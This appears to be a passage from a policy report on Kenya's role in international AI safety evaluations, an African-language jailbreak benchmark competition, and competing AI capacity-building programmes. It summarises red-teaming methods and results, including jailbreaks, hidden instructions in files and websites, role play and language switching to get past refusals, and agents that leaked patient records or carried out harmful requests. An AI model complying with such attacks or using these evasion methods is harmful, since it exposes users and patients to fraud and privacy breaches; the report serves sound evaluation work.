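KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes Kenya as the first and only African country in the network. There is little public evidence on why the founders invited it. President William Ruto had appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, eight months before the launch, and Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco. Having a technology envoy probably made Kenya easy to invite, but it doesn't show that Kenya had a testing team at the time.

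The test reports refer to "Kenya AISI", meaning an AI safety institute, and both 2025 reports credit the same four Kenyans, Angela Kinuthia, Michael Michie, Stephanie Kasaon and Jean Wangari. It is unclear whether the government employs all of them, or which part of it does. A paper by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) lists a Stephanie Kasaon of an organisation called AI Action Lab as an author. In 2026, when researchers presented a report on AI's capabilities and risks, an official from the ICT Security Directorate represented the government, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

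Adan and colleagues say the Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they give no budget, staff numbers or legal basis. If some of the four work outside government, the skill belongs partly to them and their employers, as in Rwanda's health study.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. They knew that two of the benchmarks were too easy for modern models, but they wanted to find out whether different laboratories would get the same result. Other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave "input", according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Adan and colleagues found no record of what Kenya did.

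The teams' results did not match at first. On a set of school maths problems, the American institute scored the model at 96.4 per cent, the British one at 94.8 and Singapore at 89.9. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how each team's software extracted the final answer and how long it let the model write. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team got the highest score and had put more work into its instructions to the model.

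This is a good argument for having some testing capacity at home. A government that received only the figure of 89.9 would have underestimated the model, and could not have found the error without access to the code and the raw answers, and staff able to read both.

The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Swahili and Yoruba. The worked examples with each question were in English, which may explain part of the gap. Members concluded that native speakers should help next time.

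### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models still refuse harmful requests written in languages other than English. The Network published first results on 10 February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and a fuller report in June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

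The institutes collected 699 prompts from existing public datasets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property violations, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether models refuse too much. The institutes then produced more than 6,000 new translations, often starting from machine translation, and native speakers checked them. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

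Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, using Moonshot, its free testing software. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Native speakers from the institutes then judged the same responses, following a guide that Singapore had written. Where the human and AI judgments differed, the human judgment was used.

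Vij and colleagues do not reveal which of the two models is A and which is B. On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's responses and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but every language was within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. The models were worst at resisting jailbreaks and best at resisting requests to violate intellectual property.

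At least one of the two models gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaks in Kiswahili, as in Japanese and Korean. The gap between the models in Kiswahili also reached 31 points in some categories. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them based on their English results could easily have picked the one that was less safe for its citizens.

The Kenyan team wrote the chapter on Kiswahili, which describes types of failure but gives no percentages. Models often mixed Kiswahili and English, misread questions or repeated the prompt back. Some gave part of the instructions for an illegal activity before stating that it was illegal. One said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. When someone asked what to do after a hacker got into their tax account, a model explained how to view its transactions.

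The AI judge disagreed with the human judges most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of cases), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, the rate was 5 per cent or less. When they disagreed, it was usually because the response opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice, and the AI judge treated the warning as enough. In Kiswahili it also made simpler mistakes, such as marking a response that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal.

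An AI judge can agree with human judges on most responses and still miss many of the unacceptable ones, because most responses are harmless and easy to judge. In the Japanese team's published counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, human judges found 81 of one model's responses unacceptable. The AI judge passed 40 of these, which is about half of the unacceptable responses but only 10 per cent of all responses.

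The human judges were not fully independent either. The Japanese team reported that these judges could see which model had written a response and what the AI judge had decided. Some may have followed the AI judge's verdict in doubtful cases, so the true disagreement between human and AI judges may have been higher. Most languages also had few annotators and little cross-checking.

### Testing AI agents

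The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser. An agent that fails a safety test may send money itself, rather than just give bad advice as a chatbot would. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. The Network published the exercise on 17 July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

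*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks, in English and eight other languages. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage. Most tasks came from public datasets, but Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, about an eighth of the fraud total, on topics including phishing and impersonation. It also wrote the tools for them.

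Singapore tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, and two further models acted as judges. Members' annotators then labelled each attempt as a pass or a fail. An agent had to refuse harmful requests outright to pass, while for harmless requests it had to complete the task safely or ask a sensible question. Agents that could not use the tools therefore often failed, so a low pass rate partly reflects incompetence.

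Across all the languages, the larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In Kiswahili, they passed 51 and 20 per cent. The combined rate was 35 per cent in Kiswahili and about 40 per cent in English, but the rates differ much more when the tasks are separated by type. The English figures below are averages of the two models' results in the Japanese team's chapter, and the Kiswahili figures come from the Kenyan team's chapter.

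| Type of task | Tasks per model | Passed in English | Passed in Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | 41% | 23% |
| The user is harmless, but a file or website hides a harmful instruction | 38 | 37% | 55% |
| The request is harmless but vague or risky | 25 | 48% | 50% |

The agents were much more likely to carry out an openly harmful request in Kiswahili than in English. The smaller model refused none of the 29 Kiswahili requests to leak sensitive information. The better Kiswahili result on hidden instructions may not mean better safeguards. Seah and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes read a hidden instruction as ordinary text and did not act on it, and a model may do this more often in a language it understands poorly.

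The larger model also failed in ways that matter for Kenyan clinics. It agreed to share patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented.

Disagreement between AI and human judges rose sharply in Kiswahili, where the two AI judges differed from the Kenyan annotators on about 38 and 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 per cent or less in the earlier exercise. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the highest rates. Agents' actions are harder to judge than written answers, which could explain why disagreement was high in every language. Singapore had also moved the AI verdicts off the main annotation sheet this time, so the Kenyans were probably judging more independently. In either case, a Kenyan institute could not rely on these AI judges instead of hiring Kiswahili speakers.

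### How much weaker are safeguards in low-resource languages?

The joint tests give some support to the view that safeguards weaken in low-resource languages. The clearest evidence is the fall from 41 to 23 per cent on openly harmful requests to agents, together with the poor Kiswahili results on jailbreaks. Adan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found more harmful output in low-resource languages, and a 2026 study that found gaps in the data developers use for safety training. If developers train a model to refuse harmful requests mainly in English, it may not recognise the same requests in Hausa.

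Models also did badly on jailbreak tests in Japanese and Korean, which are not low-resource languages. The Korean team compared 127 attacks to which a model had responded differently in Korean and English, and 98 worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. Seah and colleagues found no consistent ranking of languages across different kinds of agent task. The amount of text available in a language is probably only one cause of these differences, along with how much safety training a developer does in it and how good the translated prompts are.

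The size of the gap is also uncertain. Nearly all the results come from a single run, different people judged each language, and the sample was only 93 tasks. Both models in the multilingual test date from 2024, and developers have released several generations since. The tests show that good results in English do not reliably carry over to Kiswahili, but they cannot show how large the gap is in the models Kenyans use now.

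### Who did what

Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 exercises, but it was still limited to language and content. The table covers the multilingual safeguard tests and the agent tests on fraud and leaks.

| Work | Multilingual test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | Existing public datasets | Mostly public datasets, plus ten tasks from Kenya |
| Translation | Shared among members, with Japan translating one dataset into every language | Members, with Kenya responsible for Kiswahili |
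| Running the models | Singapore, with partial repeats by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Annotation guide and measures | Singapore | Singapore, with extra measures from Australia and France |
| Judging Kiswahili responses | Kenya | Kenya |
| Analysing Kiswahili results | Kenya | Kenya |
| Overall analysis | Singapore | Singapore, with comments from members |

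In the agent exercise, Kenyan staff also helped to analyse records from the cybersecurity tests. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. They argue that Kenya gained some authority over the content of the tests but none over the computers, models and scoring rules the tests need. Authority over Kenya's election technology is similarly split, as foreign suppliers have controlled the software.

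Poverty does not fully explain this division of work, since Canada, a rich country, also ran no models in any of the exercises and had a role close to Kenya's. The institutes may have agreed to share out the work this way, and it makes sense for one laboratory to run every language on the same system. But Canada has large AI research centres that could run such a test if the government asked, while Kenya's staff may see the results of one only by taking part in the joint test.

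Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead part of a joint test, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models for several years. This would probably make a joint test slower and less consistent, since the pilot showed how easily laboratories get different results from the same model. But the three institutes in the pilot learned most from finding and fixing those differences, and there is no public record of Kenya taking part in that work.

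### What Kenya can use alone

There is no public evidence that Kenya has run an AI evaluation on its own since the exercises ended. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so the Kenyan institute may have run tests it has not announced. They also found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the agent test or reuse the test's materials.

The exercises may still have built some lasting capacity. The same four people took part in both and have now judged hundreds of Kiswahili responses under a common set of rules. They also know how to write agent tasks, which few people anywhere had done in 2025. It is unknown whether they still work for the institute.

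Kenya could repeat the multilingual test without anyone's permission, even though it has no documented right to the tools and data. The prompts are public, Moonshot is free, and anyone can download the two models. Kenya would need somewhere to run the models, but Digital Umuganda ran a larger model than Gemma 2 27B on two rented chips. A Kenyan university might help, such as JKUAT, whose AI centre joined a UN-supported capacity network in July 2026. It would be harder to get an engineer who can run the software and find its mistakes, and a regular budget to pay annotators. It is unclear who paid for the Kenyans' time in the joint tests.

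Kenya also lacks an authority that would have to act on a bad result. An AI Bill before the Senate would have classified AI systems by risk and set up an advisory committee, according to EY (2026). *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that a Senate committee opposed the bill in October 2026 over concerns that its penalties and compliance rules could hold back local innovation. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee wanted legislation to wait for a national policy. A Cabinet committee on AI has existed since 30 June 2026, and its mandate includes putting safeguards in place, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Until one of these bodies has to approve AI systems before ministries buy them,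 the Kenyan institute's results have no obvious user.

The French institute's paper for the Network recommends that evaluators with few resources first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. In Kenya, the decision could be whether a public hospital may use an AI agent that handles patients' records, since the larger model in the joint test shared such records too freely.

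Kenya's government has instead been most visible in diplomacy. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Thigo said in September 2026 that Kenya was working with other countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, on a declaration about AI safety. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed a declaration the same month with the AI company Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI and research. Such an agreement could give Kenyan evaluators access to a frontier model, which the joint tests have not done, but it is unclear whether this one does.

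### A benchmark from an open competition

A 2026 competition produced far more Kiswahili test material than the Network had. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and Zindi, an African platform for data science contests, invited people to make AI models misbehave in African languages. According to the GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, and the organisers kept 4,216, from 307 people. They published the benchmark on 29 July 2026.

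The organisers first checked that each submission was complete and aimed at one of the models in the contest. They used software that compares meaning across languages to remove near-copies, so that small variations on one trick could not fill the dataset. Several AI judges then scored each attack out of 20, based on whether it was valid, whether the model had really failed, whether the participant had labelled the risk correctly, and whether the attack was specific to the culture and hard enough to be interesting. Finally, an attack had to work again under controlled conditions.

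About 1,400 of the tests, or a third, are in Swahili. Hausa accounts for 21.6 per cent, Yoruba 14.1 and Igbo 9.3, followed by Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. About 325 tests concern unsafe medical advice, and others cover misinformation, fraud, cybersecurity and hate speech. Role play was the most common technique, and some participants moved a request between languages to get past a refusal.

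These tests fill a gap in the joint exercises. Vij and colleagues acknowledged that many of their prompts were translations and that some made little sense outside their original culture, such as questions about Japanese celebrities or pupils at Japanese schools. People who speak Swahili or Hausa every day can write the scams and health rumours their neighbours would recognise. The competition also gave hundreds of Africans some practice in attacking models, compared with four Kenyans in the Network's tests.

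However, the organisers released no results by model and no failure rates, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. A health ministry cannot use the published material to find out which chatbot is safest in Swahili unless somebody runs the tests on the chatbots and judges the answers.

Even then, the scores would need careful reading. The organisers kept only attacks that had already worked on the models in the contest, so this selection would make those models look worse than others. Every test is an attack, so a model that refused every question in Swahili would get a perfect score even though it would be useless in a clinic. The Network's multilingual test avoided this problem by including harmless prompts.

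The use of AI judges is a more serious weakness. The GSMA's account of the checks does not mention human reviewers, and in the agent exercise AI judges disagreed with Kiswahili speakers on about two tasks in five. Those were different judges and a different kind of task, so the error rate here may be much lower. But the AI judges in the joint tests tended to be lenient towards the model, and a lenient judge would reject attacks that had succeeded. Some of the rejected submissions may therefore be among the subtlest. Native speakers could check a random sample of the accepted and rejected attacks to show how reliable the selection was.

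Publication also has a drawback, because developers can train their models on the 4,216 attacks. This makes the models safer against known tricks but the benchmark less informative about new ones. The Canadian institute's paper for the Network argues for withholding sensitive details such as successful jailbreaks, both for this reason and because attackers can copy them. To keep the benchmark useful, somebody would have to commission new attacks regularly and hold some back. The GSMA and Zindi have run the contest once, and a government institute with its own Kiswahili-speaking staff would be well placed to keep the unpublished attacks.

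## Competing offers of AI capacity building

Kenya's evaluators lack a regular budget for engineers and annotators, and an outside funder could provide one. Since 2025 the United Nations, China and India have all launched or proposed international programmes to build AI capacity. By December 2026 these consisted mostly of training in how to use AI, plans for more computing power and forums for governments to talk. The main exception is a network launched in India that plans to test AI systems in developing countries, but its members are research groups rather than governments.

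### The fund the UN wants to create

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly the report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity. Tier 0 countries, labelled "AI nascent", have few experts, little data and unreliable electricity. Tier 1 countries have some specialists and a few pilot projects, and tier 4 countries develop their own foundation models. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI, with initial funding of US$1 billion to US$3 billion, to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

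Governments and charitable foundations would voluntarily provide most of the money for the AI fund that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on a steering committee, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. The fund would close once it had met its goals. Guterres set the target at US$3 billion at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (2026).

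US$3 billion could pay for a lot of evaluation. The UN counts 92 vulnerable countries (the least developed, landlocked and small island developing states). If they shared the money equally over four years, each would receive about US$8 million a year. At the rate Rutunda and colleagues paid their senior doctors, having 10,000 answers judged would cost less than US$100,000.

But the plan does not require countries to test AI systems, so a government could reach tier 1 without ever evaluating one. The plan defines the minimum capacity each country needs as skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. The national AI centre it recommends for tier 0 countries would manage shared resources, lead training and take part in international talks on standards. Trained officials might still write better rules for industry.

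The report also suggests less conventional sources of money, such as asking large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. This would raise US$100 million to US$500 million on every US$1 trillion. The model is the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health agency, which has raised more than US$2.5 billion since 2006. But the platforms' contribution would be a donation rather than a tax, so a company could stop paying at any time.

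Donors would find it harder to withdraw from a scheme financed by bonds. Governments help to fund Gavi, the vaccine alliance, through legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, Gavi spends the proceeds at once, and the governments' later payments go to the bondholders. A similar scheme for AI would give some protection against a sudden withdrawal like that of the United States in 2025. However, it would bring spending forward, while evaluators need to be paid every year, and the UN thinks it would best suit large projects such as data centres.

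The UN also proposes releasing grants only when a country reaches agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. It considers this approach particularly suitable for national AI strategies, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. But a strategy is also one of the easiest milestones to meet without building much capacity.

The fund does not exist yet. In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). On 23 November he was still proposing it at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados, a high-income state, hosted in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the meeting that he expected pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral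 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no pledges to the fund, but reports that the summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity and that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

### Training and advice through the UN

The UN supports a network of national centres for AI capacity building. Saudi Arabia and Kenya started the network by inviting other governments to join. Each government nominates one or more institutions, which list the services they can provide on an "offer sheet". By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated centres, including Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). By July there were more than 20. The network is preparing blueprints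 for countries that have no centre.

A Saudi course for women is the best-documented service. It takes 26 hours over five or six weeks and ends with Microsoft's AI-900 certificate, an entry-level qualification in AI and Microsoft's cloud services. In the first year, 29,000 women registered and 6,000 from 86 countries finished. The organisers report an 89 per cent completion rate, which must exclude most of those who registered. Kenya's foreign ministry has put more than 300 women through the course.

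The course may help officials use AI sensibly, but it does not train evaluators. The network could offer more relevant help, since India's first centre is at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, which has a research group on responsible AI. The number of centres that join will matter less than whether other countries' evaluators can work at the Madras centre and who would pay them.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, gives lower-income states a chance to ask for help with testing, but it supplies no services, so another body would have to provide that help. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Joris de Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built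 a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including everyone makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has given the most direct advice on evaluation. In a brief published on 22 November 2026, it said that countries can gain AI capacity by using existing systems, adapting open-weight models or building their own, and that narrow systems for particular tasks may serve them better than frontier models. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that test sets made with native speakers let countries judge how well systems work in their own languages. It also warned that computing power and the number of people trained are incomplete measures of capacity. This advice is sound, but the panel has no money to help governments follow it.

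At Bridgetown, Guterres also asked governments to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help to apply it. Gill said countries could use the framework, which would be neither a treaty nor regulation, to build their own safety institutions. To show how unequal countries' starting points are, he cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A common test method would save a new institute some work, but the institute would still have to hire people to apply it.

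### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. The founding members that Xinhua names include Laos and Pakistan, which are lower-income states, and Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Russia, which are not.

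The agreement commits members to international cooperation on AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua mentions no budget or services for members, so it is too early to judge whether the organisation will help anyone test AI systems. A government thinking of joining would want to know who pays for the secretariat and whether members could get help examining Chinese models as well as using them.

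Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, list open-source models and the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of digital projects abroad, among the ways China presents itself as an alternative partner. Open-weight models are useful to evaluators regardless of the politics, but a ministry that runs its services on a foreign company's equipment may need that company's help to inspect those services.

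Countries can take part in both the Chinese and UN programmes. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai, and both China and Kazakhstan have nominated centres to the UN network.

### India's research network

The Indian programme is more directly about evaluation. Its founders launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five founding partners:

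- Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation
- the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras
- the Global Center on AI Governance, which works on AI policy in Africa
- ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology policy institute
- the International Innovation Corps

India's government supported the network, but research and civil society groups run it.

Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own AI safety institutes soon, whereas independent organisations already work close to where people use AI and can see harms that a laboratory would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternity care. In some local languages, the phrase for a woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could fail to recognise that she was in labour.

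The partners announced five projects for the following year. They planned to build benchmarks for AI in many languages, classify harms to women so that people could report them consistently, and study whether AI tools help doctors. Another project would develop better evaluation methods and apply them to the effects of AI on jobs. The last would help governments use test results when they buy AI systems. This project could be the most valuable, because someone would use the results, unlike those of the Kenyan institute's tests.

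Relying on civil society can leave skills concentrated in the countries where the trained groups work. If Digital Futures Lab learns how to test a health chatbot, an Indian ministry can ask for its help, but a ministry in Malawi may be no better able to run a test. Local research groups can be a good place to build these skills, as Digital Umuganda has been in Rwanda. The network will help lower-income states most if it trains such groups in many countries instead of concentrating the work among its founders.

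The network's funding is also unclear. Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data, but Digital Watch's summary of the launch gives no sums. Data on how people use a chatbot would make tests more realistic, and only the developer has it. But the network may need to test Microsoft's own products, and it will be more credible if it gets enough money from other funders to be able to publish bad results.

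The partners also hope to build on the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, under which leading AI companies agreed to share usage data and work on multilingual benchmarks. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* argues that these commitments need stronger implementation. It also calls for evidence of how AI performs on benchmarks designed for particular settings, and for procedures to withdraw AI tools that fail to respect people's rights.

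India's government offers officials from other countries about 10,000 fully funded training places a year, on nearly 400 courses. Some of the courses cover AI, and the government plans to add more.

### Other money, and what it pays for

Much larger sums are on offer for AI in general. In early 2025 an African summit on AI resolved to create a US$60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union announced €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects. Guterres warned in his 2025 report that many such announcements were preliminary and that several had no stated source of funding. He calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still be left out.

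These announcements leave it largely unclear who will pay evaluators. The African fund is meant to develop AI across whole economies, and the European money is mainly for Europe. Evaluation in lower-income states has mostly relied on individual projects, such as PATH's work in Rwanda and the GSMA's competition for attacks in African languages. Both produced useful test material, but neither funds a permanent government team. Kenya also has its declaration with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether that includes funding.

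A modest grant could therefore make a difference. Paying a few engineers and a panel of native speakers for several years would cost a donor a tiny fraction of these sums, though the state would eventually have to take over their salaries.

### Bargaining power or lock-in

Rival offers could strengthen the bargaining position of lower-income states. A government that can get computing power from China, training from India and test methods from the International Network can turn down bad terms from any of them. Kenya has taken the most advantage of these offers so far. It belongs to the International Network, helped start the UN's network, sent its technology envoy to speak at the Indian launch and signed a declaration with an American AI company. None of these partners appears to have demanded that it drop the others.

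States can also bargain together. Speakers at a session described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* argued that smaller countries can influence AI safety by pooling resources and using access to their markets, and cited the AI safety network of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as an example. This is plausible for a region with hundreds of millions of customers, if its governments can keep to a common position.

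The opposite view is that accepting one offer makes it hard to switch to another later. A ministry might train its staff on one company's tools, move its records to that company's cloud and adapt its services to its model. Each step may be sensible and even free, but after a few years, changing supplier would mean retraining the staff, moving the records and repeating every test. If the regulator has also copied the rules of the supplier's home country, a rival's product may not meet them. A competing offer then gives the government much less bargaining power than it did at the start.

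Cai and Guan warn of such renewed dependence. They recommend that agreements with foreign partners include clauses against lock-in, that countries recognise each other's testing tools, and that governments create a multilateral source of finance for capacity building. They also argue that inclusion should mean more than signing agreements, and that countries should be able to evaluate models, control procurement, build datasets and get computing power. Both work at Fudan University in Shanghai and prepared their report for the World AI Conference there, which opened the day after the new organisation's founding. Whatever their sympathies, their advice deserves attention because it would protect a country from Chinese suppliers as well as American ones.

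Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said the buyer's right to stop using them should be a condition of sale. That would help if an AI agent went wrong inside a bank. But a ministry could not easily use the switch if its clinics had no other way to work, so the right is most useful to a state that has a replacement ready.

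There is little evidence yet for either side because the new programmes have delivered so little. Kenya's elections lend some support to the lock-in argument, since changing suppliers did not by itself let the courts examine how the system worked. A government that can test rival products before signing will benefit more from the competition, because it will not have to rely on suppliers' claims.

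A more immediate problem is that competing programmes take up the time of the same few experts. Balaraman Ravindran leads the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, represents the centre in the UN network, helped to launch the Indian network and sits on the UN's scientific panel. Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, has been almost as busy. At the Indian launch, Ravindran pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. If a country has only a handful of evaluators, sending them to every meeting leaves them too little time to run tests.

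### Does the UN's plan entrench concentration?

Some civil society groups think international efforts do not address the main problem. During the July Dialogue, the Global South Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum issued a joint statement about the concentration of AI in a few hands and unequal access to resources, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. The two groups called for international discussions to deal with these inequalities differently.

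If the criticism holds for the proposed fund, public money would flow back to the companies that already dominate AI, and recipients would get more AI without gaining more control over it. The fund would help poor countries buy computing power, and its designers expect many of them to rely on cloud services, which a few large companies sell. Technology platforms might also contribute to the fund, which could make its managers reluctant to pay for tests that embarrass the platforms.

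Defenders of the UN's approach can point to the scientific panel's brief. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's argument that countries can adapt open models at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data, without depending on frontier models. In his 2025 report, Guterres also proposed an advisory group through which smaller donors and civil society could influence the fund without commercial interests dominating it.

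A country that adapts an open-weight model does not depend on the model's developer, which answers part of the criticism. But it still needs computing power, and regional pools of chips would need hardware from a small number of manufacturers. Adapting a model for a ministry also does not make the commercial chatbots on citizens' phones easier to inspect.

The fund is probably too small to affect concentration much in either direction. Private investment in AI in the United States came to US$285.9 billion in 2025, according to figures that Cai and Guan cite, and the fund's target is about one per cent of that. The fund could matter more within a recipient country, depending on what it buys. Money for cloud services mostly leaves the country, while money for recording local speech, writing test questions and judging answers mostly pays people who live there. The panel found that data can be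 reused more than any other investment in AI, yet attracts the least money. The UN's outline of the fund covers both data and computing power but does not set a share for each.

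## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Seven conditions come up repeatedly when people explain why a function survived or collapsed after outside help shrank. The table rates eight cases against them. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to tell. The last column records whether the function has survived a real reduction in help.

| Case | State pays running costs | Trained staff stay | Routine use | Law protects it | Staff can inspect and replace tools | Outside peers check quality | Planned, gradual handover | Survived a real reduction? |
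|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste, elections | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes, for running votes |
| Afghanistan, elections | Not until 2019 | No | No | On paper only | No | Partly | No | No |
| Kenya, election technology | Yes | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No donor to lose |
| Uganda, disease investigators | No | Mostly | Yes | Unknown | Mostly | Partly | Teaching only | Not tested |
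| Jordan, disease investigators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Probably |
| African medical laboratories | Often not | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Often not | A minority | Unknown | Mixed |
| Ghana, Cyber Security Authority | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Unknown | Ratings only | Partly | Not fully tested |
| Kenya, AI evaluators | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Too early |

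No case clearly meets all seven conditions. Timor-Leste, which has passed the hardest test, meets most of them at least in part, and Afghanistan fully meets none. But the conditions tend to occur together, so the table can't show which of them affected the outcomes.

### Running costs

A function continues more easily after a donor leaves if the state already pays for it. Timor-Leste was paying the core costs of its elections by 2007, and Jordan's health ministry was paying to train disease investigators before the American cuts of 2025.

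Paying may also make officials more careful about what help they accept. Elliot Berg argued this in *Rethinking Technical Cooperation* (1993), a UNDP book summarised in *Technical Cooperation in Transition*, Grevstad and Hauglin's 1994 review for Norway's foreign ministry. Donors usually offered experts, training and equipment as one free package that a ministry had to accept or refuse whole. Officials therefore had little reason to ask whether a foreign adviser was worth the cost, and treated the help as an extra. Berg wanted them to be able to choose among suppliers by price and quality.

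State funding protects a function if a donor leaves, but it does not guarantee quality. Kenya paid for its own election technology and could choose among competing suppliers, yet in 2017 its Supreme Court could not get full access to the servers. By contrast, Uganda's fellowship for disease investigators has done useful work for a decade almost entirely on American money.

### Keeping trained staff

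Much of the knowledge needed to run an election or trace an outbreak is in people's heads. Timor-Leste's electoral secretariat has drawn all its leaders from one group that the UN trained in 2001, while Afghanistan's commissions lost their leaders after most elections.

Training can lose much of its effect, as it did in Moldova, an upper-middle-income state. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on taxes, budgets and banking, spends about US$400 million a year on advice and training. Kell, Stedman and colleagues (2022) evaluated this work for the IMF's independent evaluation office in *The IMF and Capacity Development*, using 19 country cases, surveys, interviews and internal records. They found that much of the skill the IMF had built in Moldova disappeared over time, so it had to provide the same help again. The IMF had not dealt with poor pay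 and motivation across the public sector.

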